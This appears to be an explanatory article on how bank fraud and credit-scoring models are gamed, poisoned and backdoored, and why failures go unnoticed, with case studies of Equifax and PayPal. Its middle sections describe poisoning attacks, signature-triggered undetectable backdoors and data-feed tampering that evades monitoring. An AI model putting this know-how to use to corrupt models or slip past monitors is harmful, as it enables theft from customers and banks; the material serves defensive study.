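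Several details support the same conclusion. Default was more common when attempts followed each other quickly, which leaves little time to check a fact with the customer, and when the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or expenses. Higher income requires a payslip for the file, whereas an officer can simply leave out a debt. When Berg and colleagues compared an application's first rating with the later improvement, only the first rating helped to predict default.

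The problem was smaller than the number of attempts suggests. About 35,400 applications failed at first, and 84% of them still failed after the last attempt. About 5,600 ended up passing, including applications with honest corrections and loans that the customer then declined. Additional attempts are also only a weak predictor of whether a given loan will default. Going from one attempt to between two and three raised the estimated default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.5%.

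Tightening the threshold also hurt honest customers, as in the savings example. After January 2009, about 19,200 applications received a first rating of 12, 13 or 14, which the bank would previously have accepted. Of the earlier loans rated 14 after only one or two attempts, 93% had not defaulted within a year. Most of the people the bank now turned away would probably not have defaulted in that time either.

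The officers could learn the rule with little effort or risk. They got an exact rating within moments of each attempt, and unlike a card thief, they faced no penalty for a failed one. The bank checked the documents behind a random sample of loans, but there were no documents to check for debts that had been left out.

Local officials in Colombia also gamed the formula that decided who qualified for social benefits after the government showed it to them. The manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to research by Camacho and Conover (2011) cited in Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 paper.

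### Subprime lenders

Lenders can also undermine a model without entering false numbers. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig studied American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. Over those years, lenders sold more and more of the loans to investors, who priced them based on a few reported signals, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

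A lender that keeps a loan cares about everything it knows about the borrower, such as whether his job looks insecure, but one that sells the loan gets nothing for information the buyer never sees. Rajan, Seru and Vig found that lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the signals they reported to buyers. As a result, among borrowers with the same reported signals, those who received loans became steadily worse risks in ways the data didn't show.

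Models that predicted default became less accurate as lenders sold more of their loans. A model fitted to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, reflected how often borrowers with a given credit score defaulted when someone had also looked at the rest of the application. It predicted too few defaults among the later loans, and its errors were largest for borrowers about whom the unreported information mattered most.

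Falling house prices also raised defaults, so the pattern of the errors is better evidence than their size that lenders' behaviour mattered. The problem also differed from the one at the European bank, where officers falsified the signals. Here the signals could all be accurate, but their relation to repayment changed because lenders had stopped screening for anything else, so checking documents would not have revealed the problem.

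### Criminals

None of the people described so far set out to steal. The nearest criminal counterpart is a case Bloomberg reported in 2015, which Björkegren and colleagues retell. A fraudster studied an African digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, until he had worked out how its algorithm decided. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. This is a single case from a news report, and it is unclear how much of the model he understood. But he learned a secret rule from its decisions, which the Nairobi participants without the formula couldn't do in a few weekly rounds.

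Most card fraudsters, by contrast, seem not to adapt to the cardholder's behaviour before their first fraud, according to 2023 research by Lunghi and others cited in *FRAUD-RLA*. They apparently don't start by imitating the cardholder's usual shops and amounts, even though many of the bank's aggregated signals measure departures from those habits.

Despite this finding, card fraudsters may take the model into account by choosing amounts that look unremarkable for any customer, or by adjusting after the first payment goes through. The data may also miss the best imitators, whose frauds nobody notices. Still, the finding suggests that the typical card thief is less sophisticated than the attackers Carminati and colleagues simulated.

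A plausible reason is that imitating a cardholder takes work that helps the thief with only one card. He has to learn her history before the issuer blocks the card. If the next card costs 8 euros, as in the earlier example, trying it is cheaper than studying her. The man with the 30 SIM cards could spend months on his research because the lender applied the same rule to everybody, so he could reuse what he learned.

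## How can the model itself be corrupted?

The fraudsters and applicants described so far change only what they submit. An attacker can also change the model itself, so that it misjudges future payments. This can be done without a break-in, because undetected frauds enter the training data as genuine payments and the model learns from them the next time the bank retrains it.

In the invented payment score used earlier, a payment of one and a half times the usual amount, to a new payee and from an unfamiliar device, scores 0.29 and just passes. Suppose the training data contain 100 such payments, 29 of them fraudulent. A fraudster then gets 40 more through from 40 different accounts, and no victim notices. Only 29 of the 140 payments are now labelled as fraud (21%), although 69 are fraudulent (49%).

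If the retrained model gives these payments a score of 0.21 and still adds 0.8 for each extra multiple of the usual amount, the limit for this kind of payment rises from 1.57 to 2.12 times the usual amount. The fraudster can then take almost 85 euros, instead of 63, from a customer who usually spends 40. If enough of these larger payments pass too, the limit rises again.

The limit moves less when the bank already has more similar payments on record. If it had 10,000 of them instead of 100, the 40 mislabelled frauds would lower the score by about a tenth of a percentage point. Poisoning therefore works best on rare combinations of signals.

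A successful fraud also changes the victim's history, but this helps the fraudster only with that customer, while a poisoned model gives the wrong score to similar payments from all customers.

### Thirty victims over two months

Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), which they describe as the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used two sets of genuine online transfers from one Italian bank, one with 583,920 transfers from 2012 and 2013 and the other with 470,950 from 2014 and 2015. They added frauds, most of them synthetic, until about 1% of the data was fraudulent.

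In each simulation, the attacker can access 30 customers' accounts. As in Carminati and colleagues' tests, he submits only frauds that pass his surrogate model, which here rejects about nine out of ten. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank blocks that account and he loses the victim. If not, the fraud enters the training data as a genuine transaction. The bank retrains its detector every week or every two weeks, and the attacker tries to take more each time.

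The grey-box attacker in this study knows which signals the detector uses and how often the bank retrains it. Black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers each follow one of three plans, from a cautious one that raises the amounts slowly to a greedy one that raises them quickly.

The table shows averages over the three plans, with retraining every two weeks. The last two columns give the total taken from all 30 victims. The active-learning detector combines a random forest with a neural network that detects anomalies. The support vector machine is linear.

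| Detector | Genuine transfers flagged | Victims protected from the black-box attacker | Stolen by the black-box attacker | Stolen by the white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 85% | €53,000 | €274,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 89% | €55,000 | €294,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 71% | €187,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 63% | €256,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 59% | €267,000 | €502,000 |
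| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 61% | €291,000 | €920,000 |

Across the black-box and grey-box attacks, the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The bank detected fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims (Paladini and colleagues give 55% to 91% in their summary). The median delay before detection was 3 to 16 days, depending on the detector and the attack plan, but the attacker could keep stealing from the remaining victims for the full two months.

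The detectors never caught the white-box attacker, who took up to €1.03 million. Partial knowledge did not consistently help attackers, which Carminati and colleagues also found for evasion. Attackers usually took the most money with the greedy plan.

Across the six detectors, the more genuine transfers a detector flagged, the less it lost to the black-box attacker, without exception. The random forest's good result may therefore be due as much to its strictness as to the type of model. All six flagged more transfers than most banks could check. Even the most lenient flagged 4.4% of genuine transfers, while Carminati and colleagues assumed that staff could check about 1% of transactions. A bank that flagged fewer would probably have lost more.

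### How much of this was poisoning?

The published rates imply that about 55 to 114 frauds passed per limited-knowledge attack, in a dataset of roughly 476,000 transfers. That few mislabelled examples could noticeably shift a model only where it had little other data.

The study doesn't separate the effect of poisoning from that of ordinary evasion. Doing so would have required running the same attack against a detector that never retrained, or that retrained without the missed frauds. The amounts stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, but the attacker already planned to steal larger sums, and each successful fraud changed the victim's history.

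Retraining every week instead of every two weeks also made little difference in most cases. If poisoning had been the main cause, one might expect weekly retraining to help the attacker. It helped only the white-box attacker against the neural network, who took between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining, compared with €461,000 to €555,000 with retraining every two weeks.

The simulation also makes theft easier than it would be in practice. Only the detector can stop the attacker, because customers never call the bank, even after losing thousands of euros. The transfer records don't include account balances, so the attacker can steal more money than the victims have. As in Carminati and colleagues' tests, his surrogate also has the unrealistic advantage of earlier data from the target bank.

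*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a master's thesis by Ventura at the same university, gave the attacker control over more of each transfer's details and combined several models into one surrogate. With 15 victims, a white-box attacker following a cautious plan took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through domestic transfers. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000. At €2.5 million, the victims would have lost an average of about €167,000 each within eight weeks, and at least one would almost certainly have complained.

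### Training the detector on imitation attacks

Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure. The bank takes genuine transfers from its records and changes the details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the receiving account and the internet connection. It leaves the amount and time unchanged, since a careful thief would imitate those. It then takes the altered transfers that its detector misses, labels them as fraud, and adds them to the training data.

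The next table shows the black-box attacker's average haul with and without this countermeasure:

| Detector | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 |

XGBoost stopped the attack completely in four of the six combinations of attack plan and limited attacker knowledge. White-box attackers still got past every detector, but stole 18% to 84% less.

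In the paper's detailed results, the countermeasure reduced the amount stolen in 35 of the 36 combinations of detector, plan and level of limited knowledge, by between 12.84% and 100%. In the other, the cautious black-box attacker facing the active-learning detector took €61,491 with the countermeasure and €46,622 without it, an increase of 31.89%. The paper's introduction lists this increase as a reduction. According to the introduction, the countermeasure reduced the amount stolen by between 31.89% and 95.55% where it didn't stop a limited-knowledge attack completely.

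The countermeasure raised the number of false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the detector. A bank that had flagged 50 of every 1,000 genuine transfers would now flag 57 to 91. Some of the benefit may come from flagging more transfers, and the researchers didn't compare the countermeasure with a lower threshold that produced as many false positives. But flagging more transfers can't explain all of the benefit, because the active-learning detector flagged 9.4% of genuine transfers without the countermeasure and still lost €53,000, whereas XGBoost with the countermeasure lost almost nothing at a similar or lower rate.

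The method worked mainly by catching the attacker's first fraud against each victim, and it was less effective against later frauds once one had gone undetected. It also assumes that the bank starts with clean training data.

Two standard defences did little. Searching the training data for unusual records brought no consistent benefit, because these frauds are designed to look ordinary. Training a neural network on altered inputs of the kind used to fool image classifiers did not help either, and the black-box attacker took 13% more afterwards.

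### A backdoor from the model's supplier

An attacker who poisons a model through undetected fraud can't be sure what it will learn. A backdoor gives him much more control. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The model uses the applicant's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested. The model works well, but the company can take any application and calculate a tiny change that guarantees approval, perhaps to the last few digits of the amount. It can then sell this service to applicants.

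The bank would probably test the model on past applications that it had kept back from the company. This test measures accuracy on typical applications, which don't contain the secret pattern. If the pattern appears by chance in one application in a trillion, a test on a million applications would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Even then, a single wrong approval would look like an ordinary mistake.

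"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the bank can see.

If the bank can only submit applications and look at the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any type of model. It adds a check for a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The model treats part of the application as a message m and another part as its signature s:

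decision(m, s) = the company's choice, if s is a valid signature of m; otherwise the honest model's decision

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models disagree. That is infeasible if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on this assumption. Seeing other people's altered applications wouldn't help the bank forge a new signature. But if the bank could read the model's code, it might notice the signature check, which this method doesn't hide.

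Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors for two simple types of neural network that stay hidden even from someone who can inspect the whole model and its training data. The company training the model follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor in the first type would require solving problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The second type relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem. With the first type, however, anyone who sees one application before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can work out the secret and use it on any other application.

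These proofs don't show that a company could hide a backdoor this well in the tree-based models that many banks use. A loan form may also have too little room for a digital signature, since common ones are hundreds of bits long and the last three digits of a loan amount hold only about ten. A shorter code would fit, perhaps by also using different spellings of the address, but it would be easier to guess.

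Training the delivered model further on the bank's own data may not remove a backdoor, because the company can build a neural network that the usual training method leaves unchanged. The bank could remove the company's backdoor by training a new model from scratch with its own software and data, but it would then lose most of the benefit of hiring the company.

### Backdoors planted in the training data

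An attacker who doesn't build the model may still be able to alter the records it learns from. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues tested this on four public datasets, including one about loans, in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023). They planted a trigger in some of the training records, usually with a false label, and checked whether the trained model gave the answer they had chosen whenever the trigger appeared.

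One trigger set three influential signals to their most common values. Each value looked normal by itself, but no unaltered record contained all three together. In most cases, altering 3% or less of the training records made the trigger work almost every time. On the loan data, models without the backdoor were right about 66% or 67% of the time, and the backdoor barely changed that, so an accuracy test would have missed it.

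In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) developed a trigger that can also use signals with named categories, such as occupation. They tested it on five datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost, and on a model trained with Google's commercial AutoML service. It worked up to 100% of the time. Two of the four defences they tried never detected it, and the other two failed in more than three quarters of cases.

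Both studies assume that the attacker has access to the training data, which is a strong assumption for a bank. For a lender with 100,000 past loans, 3% is 3,000 records. To add that many, an outsider would have to take out 3,000 loans and repay them to get the label he wanted. An employee who can edit the database, or a company that supplies the data, could do it much more easily.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples can't hide a backdoor as well as the model's supplier can. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure has to learn from those examples a rule for which inputs contain the trigger. A bank with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule just as accurately. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule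 too hard for the bank to learn, because the model wouldn't learn it either.

The proof assumes that the bank has full access to the model and enough examples of applications with and without the trigger. The bank might get these examples from an investigation after a fraud, but it wouldn't have them for a backdoor that nobody had used yet. Kaneko tested the idea on language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of model, so it should also apply to credit models.

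### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old trick for repairing a faulty calculator. Suppose it gives the wrong answer for a random 15% of sums. To add x and y, choose a random number u and use the calculator three times:

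x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If you repeat this with many different values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the calculator always gets x + y itself wrong.

A bank could treat a suspect credit model in a similar way. It would have the model score randomly generated, ordinary-looking applications, chosen so that their scores can be combined into a score for the real one. The model would not receive the real application, which is the only one where the applicant can put a trigger.

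This works only if the outcome the model predicts follows a simple enough pattern. The proofs cover outcomes that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the signals, and certain yes-or-no rules such as small decision trees. Some allow for random noise, which any credit data would contain. But fraud often depends on unusual combinations of many signals, so its pattern may not be simple enough.

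Another approach is to score several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the scores. The noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor. Rounding every loan amount to the nearest hundred euros would similarly erase a trigger in the last two digits. But a supplier who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that survives it, and too much noise makes the model worse for honest applicants.

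### Thresholds and data feeds

An insider or intruder with access to the bank's systems may be able to raise the score's threshold instead of corrupting the model. In the invented payment score, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 would raise the limit for a payment to a new payee from an unfamiliar device to 2.12 times the usual amount, the same as the 40 poisoned payments did. The change would take effect immediately and would also raise the limit for every other kind of payment.

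He could also tamper with the data the model receives. If the system that recognises devices reported every device as familiar, the limit for a new payee would rise from 1.57 to 3.07 times the usual amount, even though the model itself was still working correctly. If the bank then retrained the model on months of this false data, it would learn to ignore devices, because a signal that never varies can't help to tell fraud from genuine payments. To undo this, the bank would have to repair the data feed and then retrain the model on correct data.

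The poisoning and backdoor results come from simulations, laboratory tests and proofs, not from investigations of real attacks on banks' live models. A milder form of the problem could have arisen at the European bank studied by Berg and colleagues, where loan officers understated customers' debts and the official records kept only the last version they entered. If the bank had refitted its model on those records, some heavily indebted borrowers who defaulted would have appeared to have little debt, and the model would have given debt too little weight.

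## Why can wrong decisions continue for weeks without a crash?

A bank usually knows within minutes when its payment system fails, because payments stop. But if poisoning, a faulty data feed or a programming mistake causes its fraud model to approve payments it should block, payments continue as usual. In simulations by Paladini and colleagues, for example, attackers kept stealing for two months.

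### A wrong score is still a valid score

Software raises an error when it can't carry out an instruction, such as dividing by zero. A scoring formula nearly always produces a score, even when its signals are false. In the invented payment score, a payment of twice the usual amount to a new payee from an unfamiliar device has a z of −0.5 and a score of 0.38, so the bank blocks it. If the device check fails and the software fills in a 0, the formula treats the device as familiar, z falls to −1.7, and the payment passes with a score of 0.15.

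Thousands of genuine payments score about 0.15 every day, so a fraudulent payment with that score wouldn't stand out. An automatic check that each score lies between 0 and 1 would find nothing wrong, and staff wouldn't see the payment because they review only those that trigger alerts.

Wrongly declined payments are easier to notice than wrongly approved ones. A customer whose card is declined at the till may call the bank within minutes, while the victim of an approved fraud may not know about it until she reads her statement. With loans, even a wrongly rejected applicant may have no reason to complain, because she doesn't know what her score should have been.

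### Thirty fewer alerts

As a made-up example, suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model raises 1,000 alerts and catches 80 of the frauds. Then someone corrupts the model, and it catches only 50.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 80 | 50 |
| Frauds missed | 20 | 50 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 920 | 920 |
| Total alerts | 1,000 | 970 |
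| Share of alerts that are fraud | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.06% | 99.03% |

The number of missed frauds has risen by 150%, but the number of alerts has fallen by only 3%, from about 1,000 a day to 970. Chance alone would typically move a daily count of 1,000 up or down by about 32, even if customers and fraudsters behaved the same way every day. Real counts vary more because people shop differently at weekends and before holidays. If the daily count typically varied by 100, the bank would need about 100 days of data before the fall in the average was three times the variation expected from chance. If the bank always sends its analysts the 1,000 riskiest payments, the number of alerts doesn't change at all.

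If 30 extra frauds pass each day and disputes take 30 days to arrive, about 900 will have passed by then. The average fraudulent card payment in the European Economic Area is 76 euros, so these would total about 68,000 euros. If the bank then takes ten days to find the cause, another 300 would pass.

The number of frauds that analysts confirm is better evidence than the number of alerts. If they check every alert, confirmed frauds fall from 80 to 50 on the first day, a drop too large to be likely by chance. But it could also mean that there was less fraud. A model that still catches 80% of frauds would also catch 50 on a day with only 62 or 63 of them.

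Dal Pozzolo and colleagues met this problem when they measured their models' performance. Suppose investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40. That is a poor result if 200 cards were fraudulent that day, but a good one if only 50 were. The researchers proposed dividing the 40 by the highest number the investigators could have found, which is 50 in the second case. But the bank can't calculate this figure that day, because it doesn't know how many cards were fraudulent until the labels arrive.

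Early reports from victims can help show whether fraud has really become rarer. Suppose one in ten victims reports the fraud within three days. Early reports would then rise from about two a day to five, while the number of frauds the analysts confirmed fell. If fraud had become rarer, both numbers should have fallen. A bank that compared them might notice the problem within a week or two, so the 30-day delay in the example is somewhat pessimistic.

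### When the labels arrive

*Label delay* is the time between a decision and its label. For most payments in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card system, it is perhaps a month, but it varies because some cardholders rarely read their statements and the bank needs time to process a dispute. EU law gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. Holders of American credit cards have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge.

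Wrong decisions on loans take longer to show. A borrower who never pays typically misses the first instalment after a month and is 90 days behind after about four. Most defaults come later, which is why the lenders described earlier count defaults over 12 or 18 months. If a lender approves 1,000 loans a month, it will have made about 12,000 before it has a full year's outcome for the first of them. Missed first instalments give an earlier warning, especially of impostors who never meant to repay, but they are little help in identifying borrowers who get into trouble in the second year.

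Late labels matter more when fraud and spending habits are changing. *Drift* is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between signals and outcomes, that makes a trained model less accurate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues looked for it in more than 75 million online card payments authorised over three years. On 54 million of these, from a ten-month period, they compared a model that they trained once with one that they retrained every day. They concluded that the data drifted. (Their text has the untouched model doing better, which would point the other way and looks like a slip.)

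In a clearer comparison, the researchers trained one model on the latest seven days of payments, with every label available immediately, which no real bank could have. They trained the other on eight days of payments, but with labels that arrived a week late. The first model did better on every measure they used despite having one day less data, so a week's delay was enough to make a model measurably worse.

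The researchers also tested how models cope with sudden change by joining payments from two non-consecutive months, which they did ten times. At the join, a model that learned only from the delayed labels lost 12.5% of its card precision, the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent. The researchers' method, which gives extra weight to investigators' recent findings, lost 7.7%. If investigators had found fraud on 40 of every 100 cards they checked before the change, they would find it on 35 afterward with the first model and about 37 with the second.

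A drop of that size would be hard to notice. Precision in the study varied widely from day to day, and it peaked in February 2015, when more cards were fraudulent than in any other month. The researchers knew when the change had happened because they had introduced it. A bank watching the same figures would have to distinguish a few missed frauds from normal changes in the amount of fraud.

Fast labels can partly make up for slow ones. When the researchers lengthened the delay from 7 days to 15 but extended the period covered by investigators' findings from 15 days to 30, the model trained on those findings improved. However, those findings contain few examples of fraud that the bank has stopped flagging.

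Dal Pozzolo and colleagues average the first model's scores with those of a second model trained on the delayed labels, but this weakness remains. In practice, only payments with an average close to 1 raise an alert. If poisoned labels lead the second model to give a fraud a score of 0.2, the average can't exceed 0.6, even if the first model scores it 1.

### Cases that never get a label

Labels are also *selective*, meaning the decision determines which cases get one. LendingClub could not have learned whether the applicants it didn't lend to would have repaid, however long it waited.

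A credit model that becomes too lenient eventually causes more defaults, which the lender can see, while one that becomes too strict may leave no such evidence. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, and 50 of the borrowers default. A corrupted model then starts to reject 100 people a month who are just as sound as the rest. The lender now makes 900 loans, 45 borrowers default, and the default rate is still 5%. The only visible change is a lower approval rate, which the lender might put down to weaker applicants. Unless it approves some applicants at random, it has no repayment data that would contradict that explanation.

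Statisticians have a standard correction for selective data, *importance weighting*. Each labelled case gets the weight

w = P(selected) ÷ P(selected | this kind of case)

Suppose investigators check one payment in 1,000 overall. A kind of payment they check half the time gets a weight of 0.002 (0.001 ÷ 0.5), and a kind they check once in 10,000 gets a weight of 10 (0.001 ÷ 0.0001). The weights reduce the influence of payments that are overrepresented among those checked and increase the influence of underrepresented ones.

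Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this correction on the investigators' findings, and the alerts became less precise. Their explanation is that the payments most likely to be fraud are also the most likely to be checked, so the correction gave the lowest weights to the examples that mattered most. To check that the method itself worked, they repeated the test with labels drawn at random from payments above 500 euros, and this time the correction improved the model.

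Those payments were selected by amount, which was known for every payment, whereas the fraud model selects payments it scores as likely to be fraudulent. Weighting also can't help with a kind of payment the model never flags, because there are no checked examples to weight.

### Failures in a small group

The corrupted model in the example missed frauds of every kind, but an attacker needs it to miss only his own. Suppose five of the 100 daily frauds are large transfers from newly registered phones, and the model used to catch four of them. If it now catches none, the number of frauds caught each day falls from 80 to 76, a drop well within the usual variation of about nine.

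A bank that tracked this group separately would notice much sooner. With an average of four catches a day, a day with none happens by chance less than 2% of the time, and two in a row almost never. But the bank would have to know which group to track. If it divided payments into 20 types of merchant, 30 countries and 5 ranges of amounts, it would have 3,000 groups and, with 100 frauds a day, an average of one fraud per group per month.

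In a group of average size, a healthy model that catches 80% of frauds would catch none in 45% of months. A group would have to go almost four months without a catch before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% standard. Even then, about 150 of the 3,000 groups would look suspicious by chance alone.

Backdoors are the extreme case, since nobody outside the attack knows that the group exists.

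### Watching for drift without labels

A bank that can't wait for labels can at least watch the signals and scores. Credit-risk departments often use the *population stability index* for this. They sort scores into bands, then compare the share of cases now in each band, a, with its share in an earlier period, e:

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

By a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means that little has changed. In the alert example, the share of payments above the threshold fell from 1.00% to 0.97%. With two bands, one on each side of the threshold, the index is about 0.000009, or roughly a ten-thousandth of 0.1. Narrower bands would raise it, but nowhere near 0.1, because only 30 payments in 100,000 have moved.

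More sensitive tests exist, but they also react to harmless changes. Suppose a popular new phone comes out, and the share of payments from unfamiliar devices rises from 5.0% to 5.3%. With 100,000 payments a day, that is more than four times the typical chance variation, so a standard test would raise an alarm on the first day. The data would have changed, but the model might still be working well.

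Monitoring more signals also produces more false alarms. Mestre and colleagues' card model uses 87 signals. If a bank tested each one daily, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, it would get about 26 false alarms a month. If the tests were independent, at least one false alarm would occur on 58% of days. To get only one a month, the bank would have to cut the chance per test to about 0.04%, and it would then miss more of the small changes an attack might cause.

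Without labels showing which payments were fraudulent, even a better test can only detect unusual data. It can't establish that the model is wrong about data that look normal. The same 100,000 payments with the same scores could include 100 frauds or 60, and the bank couldn't work out which from the signals and scores alone.

Many banks also retrain their models on a schedule, without waiting for a test to detect a change. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this *passive* adaptation and consider it more suitable when drift is gradual. Retraining this way keeps the model up to date, but since no alarm triggers it, nobody has to ask why the old model got worse.

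### Wrong credit scores at Equifax

Two accidents show how long wrong decisions can last. The first was at Equifax, one of the three nationwide American credit bureaus. The CFPB (2025), the consumer-finance regulator, found that Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Some signals depend on the current date, and the new code calculated them from a fixed date instead. If that date were a year out of date, for example, a credit card opened three years ago would count as two years old, which is also an ordinary age for a card.

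The server then applied normal scoring formulas, such as FICO's, to these signals and sent the scores to lenders. Some lenders also bought the signals to calculate their own scores, so the error could spread to models that Equifax didn't run. The regulator's summary, CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), describes the cause as "test code" in a live system.

Equifax (2022) says it fixed the error on 6 April, while the CFPB gives 8 April, so the error lasted about three weeks. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. It had earlier announced that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The two 25-point figures are compatible if the earlier one also includes scores that were too high, which could have led lenders to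 underestimate a borrower's risk.

Most scores didn't change. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*, the housing agency Freddie Mac told its clients on 1 June that about 12% of the scores from those three weeks might be wrong. A lender that compared its average score with the previous month's might therefore have seen nothing unusual.

Consumers couldn't easily have found the error either. In a second statement, Equifax (2022) said that the information in people's credit reports was unaffected, so an applicant who checked her report would have found every account and payment correct, with no sign that the score was wrong. Repayment data would have been little help in finding the error for a year or more, and would never have included the people lenders rejected because of it.

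Equifax did not explain in its statements how it found the problem. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* dates the discovery to March 2022. If that is right, Equifax found the error within two weeks but needed at least six more days to fix it. The company later said moving the server to its new cloud system would add controls and monitoring to help detect such errors.

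The public learned about the error much later. Equifax began telling lenders in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Credit Scores for Millions Were Wrong* (Cronin, 2022). Equifax published its first statement on 2 August, 138 days after the error began. The error went uncorrected for only the first three weeks of that period, and the rest shows how long a company can take to assess and disclose one.

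To measure the damage, Equifax had to recalculate the scores with corrected code and compare them with those it had sent out. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses this analysis to define the class as people for whom Equifax reported a score or signal to a third party that differed from the corrected one. Kiplinger puts their number at roughly 4 million. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, about $25 per person before legal fees, though only those who file a claim will share the money.

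A federal court in Georgia gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, as Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports, and the final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. Equifax denies liability. It had already agreed to pay New York $725,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The CFPB also imposed a $15 million penalty in January 2025, but that covered the company's handling of consumer disputes as well as the scoring error.

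### Unchecked direct debits from PayPal

PayPal often uses direct debit to collect what its German customers spend, and it filters out suspicious debits before sending them to the banks. In late August 2025 this filter failed "completely or for the most part", according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report that heise online's *Paypal* summarises. Several banks noticed the suspicious debits and stopped all payments from PayPal on 25 August. PayPal first spoke of a temporary service interruption. It later blamed a "human programming error" in an update, as heise online's *Paypal disruptions* reports.

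The Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked payments at more than 10 billion euros. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, drawing on Reuters, notes that the newspaper didn't specify its sources and that a banking source gave a wider range. Ten billion euros would be over 330 euros for each of PayPal's roughly 30 million German customers. That is a lot for a few days of shopping, so either the figure is too high or some of the debits were very large.

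KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026) supports the second explanation. It evidently describes the same incident, though it doesn't name PayPal. It mentions individual debits of several hundred million euros and says the filter was off from Friday evening to Monday morning.

KPMG is more critical of the banks than the press reports were. It argues that their systems mostly looked for unusual behaviour by individual customers, not for a sudden surge of faulty debits from one large company. It also says that many banks ran their checks only on working days and had nobody reviewing alerts at the weekend. According to KPMG, the full extent of the problem became visible only on Monday evening, and the banks could analyse it only on Tuesday morning. This is consistent with the press reports if the banks stopped the payments before they understood how many were affected. KPMG sells reviews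 of fraud controls, so it has a reason to emphasise the gaps, but its account of the weekend would explain why even such obvious errors took days to stop.

There is little public evidence of actual fraud. it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe* quotes the association of German savings banks confirming "unauthorized direct debits", and KPMG's description of how criminals might have exploited the gap is hypothetical. Much of the documented harm came from the banks' response. They blocked everything, including genuine payments, so shops went without their money and some customers' PayPal accounts showed a negative balance. PayPal told heise online that less than 5% of its German customers were affected, but that could be as many as 1.5 million people. It was still correcting accounts more than a week later.

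### Why one error surfaced faster

| | Equifax, 2022 | PayPal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Some signals used a fixed date | A fraud filter let debits through unchecked |
| Time until someone stopped it | About three weeks | About three days |
| Time until the public knew | 138 days | About five days |

PayPal's failure affected the whole stream of debits at once, and some of the amounts were impossible for a private customer, so the banks could see the problem without waiting for labels. They also had fraud systems independent of PayPal's and a strong reason to act, since they would have had to deal with customers whose accounts had been wrongly debited.

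Lenders had no comparable check on Equifax. Many buy scores because they can't calculate them themselves, and a score 25 points too low looks like the score of a slightly riskier person. A lender that also bought scores from another bureau might have noticed a difference, but scores often differ between bureaus anyway because each holds different data.

Both errors came from faulty software updates, and nobody was trying to hide them. An attacker who corrupts a model would want its errors to resemble Equifax's, where the wrong scores were plausible and most cases were unaffected. If PayPal's filter had passed only a few thousand extra ordinary-sized fraudulent debits a day, the banks would have had little reason to stop any payments that Monday. The first clear sign would probably have come from account holders, who have up to eight weeks to reverse a direct debit without giving a reason.

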